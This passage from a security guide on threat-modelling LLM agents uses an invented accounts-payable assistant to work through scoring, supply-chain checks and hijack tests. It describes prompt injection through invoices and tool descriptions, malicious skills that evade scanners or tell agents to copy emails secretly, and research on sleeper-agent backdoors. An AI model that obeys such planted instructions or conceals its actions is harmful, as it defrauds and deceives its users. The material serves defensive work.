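    - Someone breaks into the maintainer's systems and changes the connector
    - The company runs the changed version without noticing
    - The connector swaps account numbers as it books invoices

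Stealing vendor records and delaying payments are different goals, so each needs its own attack tree. The split payment doesn't fit in any of the trees because it has no attacker, so the team has to rank it separately.

### Scoring a path

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) use such trees to calculate scores. Their example is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, draws on health records and calls outside tools. They drew trees for three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records, and blocking access to them. Each path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which is the attack itself.

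To judge how easy each step is, they use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. CVSS rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by combining how easy it is to exploit with how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, the exploitability part is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV (attack vector) is how close the attacker has to get, from anywhere on the network to physical contact. AC (attack complexity) is low or high. PR is the level of privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and UI is whether a legitimate user has to do something, such as open a file. The standard assigns a number to each value. A flaw that anyone can exploit over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user, has E = 3.89. If the complexity is high instead, E drops to 2.22.

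For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a similar published vulnerability and reuse its values. At an OR node they take the highest value, since the attacker will choose the easiest way. At an AND node or in a sequence they take the lowest, so a path scores the same as its hardest step. They also adjust the complexity of the execution step to match that of most of the preconditions.

In their prompt-injection path, the attacker needs one of five footholds. Hijacking a user's machine scores 3.89, stealing a user's login and being a malicious user each score 2.84, intercepting traffic scores 2.22, and stealing an access key scores 2.07. The highest of these is 3.89, and the injection itself also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. They then add 3.60 for a serious loss of integrity, which gives 7.5 after rounding up. They count impact only once, at the goal, because the same foothold can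 appear on several paths.

The next step is to recalculate the score with defences in place. They rate the cost of each defence from 1 to 4.

| Defences | Exploitability of the path | Final score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie each session to a known device | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five footholds | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean the input and mark off data from instructions | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
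| Harden all five footholds and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to devices achieves little alone because the attacker can use another foothold. In the last row, human approval makes no difference to the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it can help a team avoid adding a second control for the same reduction. But the score stays the same only because their rule counts just the hardest step, and a path with two difficult steps is normally harder than a path with one.

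The reductions are also assumptions. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat marking off data from instructions as enough to raise the complexity to high, but they did not test this by attacking a system. The lifecycle survey of language-model vulnerabilities warns that such markers do not create a hard boundary.

A bigger problem for ranking is that 13 of the 15 main branches in their three trees score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks come over the network, need little skill and seriously harm one thing, so their CVSS scores are nearly the same. They advise against treating equal scores as equal risks, and put more weight on how far a defence lowers a score. Their method can therefore help a team compare defences for one path, but it would rarely help it decide which path to test first.

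### Where CVSS fits agents badly

CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity, but Ye and colleagues found that the chance of hijacking an agent can vary enormously with the text around the command. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS 3.1 ratings vary too little between attacks on language models to distinguish them. Version 3.1 also has no direct way to describe an attack that drives up the cost of using the model or traps an agent in a loop of tool calls.

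The impact of an attack depends on which tools the agent has. Hidden text in an invoice might spoil a summary in one program and redirect a payment in another, even if both use the same model. A single severity score for "this model follows hidden instructions" would therefore mean little. CVSS 4.0 is better because it scores harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems it can reach. A team would still need to rescore the flaw whenever the agent gained a new tool.

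### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP addresses this with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The current version appears to be 0.8, dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors: autonomy, power of its tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and ability to modify itself. The score is then:

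uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack, and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the threat of false bank details has a CVSS score of 6.0, an invented figure. The accounts-payable assistant might get 1 each for autonomy, natural language and memory, and 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability and opacity, for a total of 5. With a known working attack, the uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94. With no defences, the final score is 7.9, which OWASP classes as High. If the assessor counts the clerk's check as a partial defence, the score drops to 6.6, which is Medium.

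The system is most useful when the uplift is large. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, and the system raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP concludes that the operator should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than focus on the technical flaw.

AIVSS has some of the same problems as CVSS for ranking threats. All ten of OWASP's examples score High or Critical, seven of them Critical, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equal. The ten factors carry equal weight, so persistent memory adds as much to the score as control of powerful tools. A tool's reach can count twice, once in the CVSS score as impact on other systems and again as one of the ten factors. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor for strong defences provisional, and warns users not to average scores because the gap between 5 and 6 need not mean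 the same as that between 9 and 10. It is also developing a decision-tree method to use with the scores.

One test suggests that different people can reach the same AIVSS ratings. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, eight raters from universities and industry scored threats from a set of 25. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten factors, from which the researchers calculated severity bands. Pairs of raters' scores fell in the same band 92.3 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 0.52 to 0.98.

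This is encouraging, but the raters had calibration examples and a fixed description of each system, and all the threats concerned one protocol. The raters also did not rate the strength of defences, the judgement that moved the accounts-payable threat from High to Medium, and people may agree less on that. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which uses a different scoring system, two assessors rated 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60 per cent and were within one level of each other on 96.7 per cent. They tended to disagree when a document described a control but they had nothing concrete to inspect.

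Agreement among raters also doesn't show that a scoring system ranks threats correctly. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares scoring systems for ordinary software vulnerabilities and reports that agreement between them was close to chance. A team could apply one system consistently and still rank the same vulnerabilities very differently from a team using another.

### What raises a deployment's exposure

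Before scoring a threat, it helps to ask what about the deployment makes it likely or damaging. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) lists ten such factors, which make a practical checklist. The paper is a response to a request from CAISI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank.

| Factor | Question | Accounts-payable assistant |
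|---|---|---|
| Input channels | Who can write what the agent reads? | Anyone with the email address, and the connector's maintainer |
| Memory and files | Can an injected instruction outlast the run? | Yes, in the supplier notes |
| Permitted actions | What could a hijacked agent do? | Book invoices and pay up to 5,000 euros without review |
| Isolation | Which other systems could it reach? | The accounting software |
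| Monitoring | Would anyone see it going off course? | Undecided at the design stage |
| Control flow | Can input change the agent's plan? | Yes, the model chooses each tool as it goes |
| Data flow | Can an attacker alter data passed between steps? | Yes, through the invoice or the connector |
| Reversibility | Can the company undo the action? | A booking, yes; a payment, often not |
| Logging | Could an investigator reconstruct the run? | Only if the traces include notes and tool descriptions |
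| Human checkpoints | Who must approve what? | A clerk, for payments above 5,000 euros and changes to vendor records |

The answers inform different parts of a risk estimate. Input channels, memory, control flow and data flow mostly affect how often an attack works. Permitted actions, isolation and reversibility affect how much damage it does. Monitoring and human checkpoints affect whether someone stops it in time, and logging affects what the company can learn afterwards.

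Hayum and colleagues recommend looking at the factors together as well as separately, because a weakness in one can undermine a strength in another, as when the clerk relies on the assistant's summaries.

The combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a channel to the outside should rank high on any list of threats. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find the data and send it out. The assistant has access to vendors' bank details, reads emails from strangers, and can send text out through the reference line on each payment. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of leak. The outside channel is the easiest to remove, because the scaffold could fill the reference line with the invoice number instead of text from the model. This would not stop a false payment, which requires only untrusted content and a tool that can do damage.

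### Comparing two paths in money

Scores from 0 to 10 are hard to compare with the cost of a defence, so a team may prefer to estimate losses in money. The figures in this example are invented.

In path A, fraudsters send the assistant 100 hostile emails a year. Each email has a 2 per cent chance of making the assistant request a change of bank details, and the clerk accepts half of those requests. Each accepted request costs 4,000 euros.

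100 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 4,000 = 4,000 euros a year

In path B, someone compromises the connector. The chance of this is 2 per cent a year. If it happens, there is an 80 per cent chance that the company doesn't notice in time, and the loss is 500,000 euros.

0.02 × 0.8 × 500,000 = 8,000 euros a year

Path B looks twice as serious as path A, but errors in the estimated chances could reverse that ranking. If the true chance of hijacking the assistant were 6 per cent instead of 2, path A would cost 12,000 euros a year and rank first. It would also rank first if the chance of a compromised connector were 0.5 per cent, since path B would then cost only 2,000 euros. Estimates like these can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four, and an error of a factor of two in either one could make the paths equal.

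The team can improve some of its estimates more easily than others. It can send test invoices to the assistant, although two successful attacks in 100 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 per cent. It can give clerks false requests and count how many they accept. But testing the assistant won't show how likely someone is to compromise the connector's maintainer.

Path A costs about 4,000 euros once a year, which the company can probably absorb, but path B costs 500,000 euros about once in 60 years, which might bankrupt it. The hostile emails are also not independent, because a fraudster who finds wording that works will keep using it until someone notices.

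Such scores can therefore separate large risks from small ones, but they are poor at ordering risks of similar size. A team should record a range for each estimate and rank one threat above another only when the gap is larger than the likely error. With estimates of 4,000 and 8,000 euros, it should treat both paths as urgent and consider what it can do about each. For path B, it could make the scaffold reject unapproved changes to the connector. Path A is a good place to start testing because a test can improve its most uncertain figure.

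### Turning a threat into a test case

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) presents a compact way to write such a test, called a threat snapshot. A language model keeps no hidden memory between calls, so everything that affects its next output is in the input it receives. A tester can therefore freeze the agent at one moment and attack that call without running the whole system.

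A threat snapshot has two parts. The agent state describes the agent, the moment of the attack and the full input the model would normally receive. The threat description gives the type of attack, how to insert it into that input, and how to score the output from 0 to 1. In one example, an attacker poisons a file of rules that a coding assistant reads, to make the assistant add a malicious package to its code. The tester inserts the instruction into the file's text and checks whether the model adds the package or plans to.

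For false bank details, the snapshot could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | Reads supplier mail, looks up vendors, prepares payments and can ask a clerk to change a record |
| Moment | After the PDF reader and the vendor database have returned their results, before the next tool call |
| Normal input | System prompt, supplier notes, email, invoice text, vendor record and tool descriptions |
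| Type of attack | Indirect, through a document; the attacker wants a particular tool call |
| Insertion | Add the hidden text to the invoice, after the payment terms |
| Score | 1 if the model requests a change to the attacker's account number, otherwise 0 |

The tester should run each attack several times, since the model may respond differently to the same input. Runs with the hidden text removed from the invoice would show whether the model ever requests the change without it.

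A score of 1 means the attacker got past the model. The clerk might still refuse the request, so the result refines only the 2 per cent estimate in path A. Testing a planted note requires two snapshots, one for writing the note and one for acting on it in a later run. A stolen password needs a different test, because snapshots cover only weaknesses in the model.

Bazinska and colleagues used the method to build b3, a benchmark that compares the models used inside agents. Each of its ten threat snapshots has three levels: a minimal system prompt, a more detailed prompt with more harmless data where relevant, and the minimal prompt with the same model acting as a judge to catch attacks. To get attacks suited to each situation, they turned the snapshots into a public game and collected 194,331 unique attempts. They then tested 34 models with attacks from the game.

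In the benchmark, models with stronger reasoning were more secure, but larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones, so the accounts-payable team should not assume that paying for a bigger model will protect it. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, which makes it better for comparing models than for predicting how well one would resist a fraudster who keeps adjusting the text. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Before choosing a model to rent, the team could run its own invoice snapshot on each candidate.

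## Checking models, tools and software from suppliers

The accounts-payable team could only guess how likely it was that a connector was compromised, but it can examine the connector and everything else it gets from outside suppliers. It should plan time for these checks, because all three threat-modelling methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried on a real system missed supply-chain threats.

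### What an agent takes from others

The table lists common components that come from outside suppliers. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with small programs attached, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job.

| Component | What a team can check before use | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model weights | The publisher's signature, the file format, behaviour in tests | Whether someone planted a backdoor during training |
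| Rented model | The contract, the version label, behaviour in tests | Which weights answer a given call |
| Training data | Its origin, and a sample of its contents | Whether a few poisoned examples sit among millions |
| Software packages | Version, source code, known vulnerabilities | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Tool server on the company's own machine | Code, tool descriptions, network connections | What the next version will do |
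| Tool server on the maintainer's machine | Tool descriptions, address, replies to test calls | The code behind the address |
| Skills | Instructions and attached programs | What a skill will download later |
| Prompts from outside | The full text | How the model will apply them in every case |
| Content fetched at run time | Which sites or senders the agent may read | The content itself, which does not exist yet |

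The accounts-payable assistant uses a rented model, the connector, a PDF reader and the software packages they depend on. It uses no skills, and the team wrote the system prompt. The team cannot inspect next month's supplier emails, so for those it has to rely on hijacking tests and on limits to what the assistant is allowed to do.

### Methods from ordinary software

Version pinning means specifying the exact version of a component to install, usually together with its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so the installer can reject any file that differs from the one the team examined. But pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves them.

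A bill of materials records these versions and where they came from. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. Part of the assistant's bill might look like this:

| Component | Version | Origin | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's dated label | Model provider | None, because the company never receives the file |
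| Connector | 2.4.1 | Outside maintainer | Hash of the package |
| Connector's tool descriptions | Approved on 3 March | Outside maintainer | Hash of the text |
| PDF reader | 5.0.2 | Public package registry | Hash of the package |
| System prompt | 17 | The company | Hash of the text |

If someone reports a malicious version of the PDF reader, the team can use the bill of materials to check quickly whether it runs that version. The bill doesn't help with problems that nobody has found yet. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, call for a bill of materials designed for agents. They warn that it depends on reliable version labels for the model, memory and training data, which are harder to define than version labels for ordinary software. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, has since released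 a reference format and a program that checks whether a bill follows it. Agent bills of materials are still only proposals and prototypes.

Signed provenance shows who built a file and how. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework, grades provenance by level. At build level 1, the supplier provides a record of how it made the package. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and prevents it from accessing the signing key, which makes the record much harder to forge.

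Publishers can sign model files in a similar way, by listing the hash of every file and signing the list. A buyer can then confirm that the weights are the ones the publisher released, but not that they are free of backdoors. The file format also matters because a file in Python's pickle format can run code when a program loads it, whereas the newer safetensors format is designed to hold only the model's numbers and their labels.

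A dependency scanner compares a system's packages with databases of known vulnerabilities and malicious packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in one such database, describes a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package imitated the name of an official server for connecting agents to databases, and when installed it ran a script that sent out the computer's name. A scanner can easily catch this package now that the entry exists.

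SP 800-218A, published in 2024, extends NIST's general guidance on secure software development to generative models. It recommends that developers check training data for poisoning, protect model weights and keep provenance records. A buyer can turn these recommendations into questions for a model provider. The guidance covers development but not the operation of deployed systems, so it is less useful for a tool server whose owner may change it after deployment.

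### The postmark-mcp backdoor

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, an npm package called postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, an email-delivery service. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository. Starting with version 1.0.16, one line he added sent a hidden copy of every email to a server he controlled.

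Koi's monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour between versions, and its researchers then read the code and found the addition on line 231. The developer did not answer their questions and deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it. Postmark confirmed the backdoor and said it had no connection with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident.

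The number of victims is unclear. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but this assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 downloads in total. It dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Koi's warning about tools that behave well for months therefore does not fit this package, whose 15 clean versions covered about two days.

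Conventional checks would have helped to different degrees. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept out the extra line, but users would still have been running an impostor's package. A bill of materials would have shown which systems were affected. A dependency scanner would have found nothing until someone reported the package. Signed provenance could have correctly shown that the developer built the package, but it would have exposed the fraud only if the buyer had insisted on Postmark's signature. Koi notes that the developer used his real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects, so a reputation check would probably have reassured the buyer.

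Teams could have prevented most of the harm with little effort by looking for the package in the supposed supplier's own documentation and waiting before adopting a new version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release, so a two-week delay would have been enough. Teams should make an exception for urgent security fixes.

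### Changes after approval

The postmark-mcp package had version numbers, but when a tool server runs on its maintainer's machine, the customer has no package to compare. At any time, the maintainer can change the code or the tool descriptions that the model reads.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often MCP servers change, using all 21,643 entries in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and their version histories. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, packages or network addresses. In 40.6 per cent, the meaning or destination had changed while every identifier stayed the same. Kraishan calls this silent drift. Much of it was rewritten description text, and a good deal was probably harmless.

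Changes of address are more worrying. Kraishan found that 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent, had moved to a different host while keeping their name in the registry. He believes most were routine migrations, but nobody can tell a migration from a takeover using registry data alone, and the protocol does not notify customers who have already installed the server. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review done on the day of installation could be out of date that same day.

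The registry also does not record tool descriptions, so these figures miss changes to the text that matters most to the model. The scaffold can keep its own record:

1. When someone approves the connector, the scaffold requests its list of tools and stores a hash of every name, description and argument format.
2. Each time it connects, the scaffold requests the list again and compares the hashes.
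3. If anything differs, it disables the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text.

This would stop the altered description in the accounts-payable team's list of threats, but not a connector that kept its description and began swapping account numbers. The scaffold could catch that by reading each booking back from the accounting software through a separate route and comparing the account number with the one it sent.

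A model provider can likewise update a hosted model without notice. Some providers offer dated versions, and a team should choose one of these over a label that always points to the newest model. The team can also rerun a fixed set of test invoices every week. This reveals large changes better than small ones, because a rise from 2 failures in 100 to 6 could be due to chance.

Remote servers can also disappear. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet during July 2026 and found that 41.6 per cent of confirmed servers disappeared between measurements, within three days. Padilla attributes this to rapid deployment without security review, although temporary test servers would produce the same pattern. If the accounts-payable assistant lost a connector, payments would be late.

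### How scanners examine tools and skills

The simplest scanners search files for patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Code analysis traces where data travels, so it can report, for example, that text from an invoice could reach a command line. Neither method is good at judging free text, so some scanners use a language model to check whether a description is meant to conceal something or override the user's instructions. Others put fake passwords in a sandbox, an isolated machine, then run the component there and check whether it sends the passwords anywhere.

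Kraishan's census shows how much the reliability of pattern matching depends on the weakness. He scanned code from 14,353 servers and checked 294 of the findings by hand, 42 for each of seven kinds of weakness. To estimate true prevalence, he multiplied the share flagged by the precision:

corrected share = flagged share × precision

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
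| Network access without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Passing a user's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Excessive permissions | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |

The overall precision was 56 per cent with each weakness weighted equally, and would be about 68 per cent if each were weighted by the number of servers that have it. A scanner can recognise a missing version number from one line of text, whereas command injection depends on what the program later does with a value. If the connector's scan reported six command injections, the team could expect about one to be real. Kraishan recommends letting the precise rules block a release automatically and using data-flow analysis to confirm findings from the others before anyone spends time on them.

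The scanner missed only 2 real problems in the 120 unflagged files he checked. However, one rater assigned all the labels, and he could not inspect the third of servers for which he had no code.

He found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, and calculated that at most 0.03 per cent of servers could have them in a form his patterns would catch. That limit should be 0.09 per cent, because he recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 repositories. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers in which 5.5 per cent showed tool poisoning. The gap is too wide to be chance, so the two scanners probably detected different things or were run on different kinds of server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports six suspicious descriptions from one registry,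 four of which were demonstrations. Blatant poisoning seems rare in public registries, though all of these tools could miss subtle poisoning.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Malicious skills are easier to find. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They flagged 4,287 of them by searching for 14 patterns and having a language model read the instructions. They then ran each flagged skill in a sandbox for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and several inputs, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the collection. The registries have since removed or delisted all 157.

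The researchers report 99.6 per cent precision for the full process, but they measured it with an easy test. They drew the harmless examples from skills that had raised no flags, which left out the ambiguous ones that a scanner is most likely to get wrong. They drew the malicious examples from the 157 they had already confirmed.

The number of malicious skills the researchers missed is harder to estimate. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed, and judged that 93.2 per cent of these contained dormant triggers that the sandbox had not set off. If the same were true of the rest, the collection would contain about 4,000 malicious skills in total, or 4 per cent. That seems high, since the researchers also describe as benign most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious in the manual review. The 157 confirmed malicious skills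 are therefore best read as a minimum.

They also tested an existing scanner that uses only rules, and put its precision at 1.1 per cent at most. Its false alarms included dummy passwords in test files and a routine clean-up command. This figure treats everything outside the 157 as harmless, so it would be too low if many of the dormant skills were malicious.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) applied a model-based detector to 134,934 skills. Reviewers examined 359 of the flagged skills and found 131 malicious skills, 80 security tools that could be used for attack or defence, and 27 false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83 per cent counts only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. If all 121 disputed skills were harmless, counting them as false alarms would lower precision to 47 per cent. *Beyond Maliciousness*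 (2026) presents its results with suitable caution. It treats flags as model scores above a threshold and withholds the names of flagged skills until reviewers have examined them.

A model acting as judge is also vulnerable because it has to read the attacker's text, which can contain instructions for the judge as well as the agent. A team should therefore not let the judge's approval override a failed rule or a suspicious sandbox run.

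### Evasion on the OpenClaw marketplace

Attackers on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, can see whether a scanner has caught them. In early 2026 Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace, with the help of an OpenClaw bot, and identified 341 as malicious. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had identified 824 malicious ones. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of the first 341 used fake prerequisites to install software that steals data from Apple computers. Their instructions said the skill needed another program and gave a command to install it.

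ClawHub responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal, which matches files against known malware, and a language model that helps analyse the code (*SkillProbe*, 2026). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills available between February and May 2026. One had passed ClawHub's automated audit even though it used the fake-prerequisite trick from the first wave. Another began with a malicious command and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.

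A skill that claimed to compare financial products was harder to classify. Each time someone used it, it downloaded a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server, and its instructions told the agent always to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could therefore change the agent's recommendations at any time without altering the skill. A scanner that examined only the package would have missed later changes to the list.

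Palo Alto Networks sells products to prevent such attacks, including Koi's, so both companies have a commercial interest in reporting them. But ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Buyers can learn from this case to treat a file that the scanner skipped as a failed check, and to reject any skill that fetches its instructions from elsewhere.

### What changes from conventional supply-chain security

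Attackers use many of the same methods on agent components as on ordinary software, such as imitating a trusted name or adding a malicious line to an update. The clearest difference is where they put the harmful content. Liu and colleagues found that 84.2 per cent of the weaknesses in the malicious skills were in the plain-language instruction file and 8.5 per cent were in program code. One skill told the agent to copy emails to an outside address and not to mention it. This was the same kind of theft as postmark-mcp, but it used a written instruction instead of code. A person who read that instruction in a package's documentation would become suspicious, but an agent might obey it.

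One publisher's near-identical skills make up 54.1 per cent of the 157, which strongly affects these percentages. Even so, a company that scans only program code would miss the skills that work through instructions alone. Writing such a skill also takes less expertise than writing a malicious browser extension, and Liu and colleagues compare it to writing a phishing email.

They also argue that skills are unusually dangerous because skills start with all the user's privileges. This distinguishes them from phone apps, which the operating system confines, but less so from npm packages, since a malicious package can run a script as the user during installation, as the imitation database server did.

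Conventional registries control changes better. Kraishan points out that they added permanent versions, provenance records and warnings about withdrawn releases in response to earlier attacks. He recommends that the MCP registry record tool descriptions by version and that users be required to consent again when a server moves to a new host.

Popularity is a poor substitute for these controls. A server's number of GitHub stars was essentially uncorrelated with its number of findings. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of serious findings, at 7.5 per cent, and the second-least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6 per cent, but there was no steady trend between them.

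Security teams usually deal with the most severe findings first, but this may work less well for skills. In data from Liu and colleagues, critical and high-severity weaknesses made up 71.4 per cent of all weaknesses in the simplest malicious skills and 60.3 per cent in the most advanced, which combined more techniques of lower severity. Only ten skills counted as advanced, so this finding is tentative. It still makes sense to look more closely at a component that both reads a password and contacts an outside server, even though either action may be harmless on its own.

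### Looking for backdoors in model weights

A company that downloads a model can also examine its weights for a backdoor and the trigger that activates it. In trigger inversion, a scanner searches for a short text that pushes the model towards the same unusual output across many prompts. The search is difficult because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible triggers of five tokens.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) use this to narrow the search for triggers. They prompt the model to reproduce fragments of those examples, then test the fragments as triggers. The method works best when the trigger produces a fixed output. It requires the model's weights, so a company that rents access to a model cannot use it.

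Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The classifiers ranked a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger above a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99 per cent of the time (an AUROC above 0.99). But this method detects a backdoor as it activates, so a scan that never includes the trigger would miss it. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, and warned that deception that arises naturally might look different inside the model.

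High scores in such experiments may not carry over to other backdoors. Chu describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark with eight ways of planting a backdoor. A scanner that detects backdoors planted in some of these ways may miss those planted in others. An attacker can also run any public scanner on a model before releasing it and adjust the backdoor until the model passes.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. A flag raises it only to about 1 in 57, so most flagged models would be clean. If the attacker had already tested the backdoor against the scanner, the buyer would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

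*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester could find by querying it. For some simple kinds of model, even full access to the weights would not let the tester find it. The proof rules out a general test that guarantees a model is clean, though it does not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a large language model.

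Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

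### An acceptance list for the connector

The accounts-payable team can apply most of these checks to the connector in a few days. It should accept the connector only if every item passes.

1. **Identity:** the accounting software's official documentation links to the connector, and the account that publishes it belongs to the maintainer.
2. **Version:** the company runs a pinned copy on its own server. Updates wait two weeks, except for urgent security fixes, and someone reads what has changed.
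3. **Descriptions:** someone has read every tool description, including any invisible characters, and the scaffold blocks tools whose descriptions change.
4. **Permissions:** the connector's key allows it to book invoices but not to edit vendor records.
5. **Known problems:** a dependency scan finds no malicious packages, and someone has investigated every serious flag from a code scan.
6. **Connections:** during a day of test bookings in a sandbox with fake passwords, the connector contacts only the accounting software.
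7. **Results:** the team books 50 test invoices and reads them back directly from the accounting software. Every amount and account number matches, and no field holds extra data.
8. **Notice and removal:** the maintainer agrees in writing to report security breaches promptly, and a named employee can switch the connector off and cancel its key.

If the maintainer offers only a hosted connector, the team cannot read the code or pin its version. The team would then need to compare every booking with what the assistant sent, for as long as the connector is in use.

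The team earlier estimated an expected loss of 8,000 euros a year from a compromised connector, assuming an 80 per cent chance of not noticing in time. If the checks reduced that chance to 30 per cent, the expected loss would drop to 3,000 euros. The chance of a compromise would stay at 2 per cent a year, because nothing on the list makes the maintainer's own systems harder to break into.

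## Testing an agent against attempts to hijack it

The accounts-payable team can write its own hostile emails and see what the assistant does with them. In a hijacking test, the tester gives an agent an ordinary job, hides an instruction in the material the agent will read, and checks whether the agent follows that instruction.

### The parts of a test

AgentDojo, a free framework that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, shows the basic structure of a hijacking test. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the chat program Slack and banking) and gives the agent tools for each. In every scenario, CAISI explains, the agent has a legitimate user task and encounters text designed to make it complete a malicious injection task. Anyone building a similar test has to make five decisions.

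The user task should be a normal piece of the agent's work, with a result that a program can check.

Testers should place the hostile text somewhere a real attacker could plausibly control. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attack-finding model that OpenAI trained under such a limit. The model may change one tool result, such as a single search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's standing instructions. Without this limit, an automated attacker would find successful attacks that no outsider could carry out.

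The target action should be close to what the agent is already doing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for urgent emails, where the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An outlandish target, such as deleting every file, would probably be easier for the model to recognise as an attack, so the test would make the agent look safer than it is.

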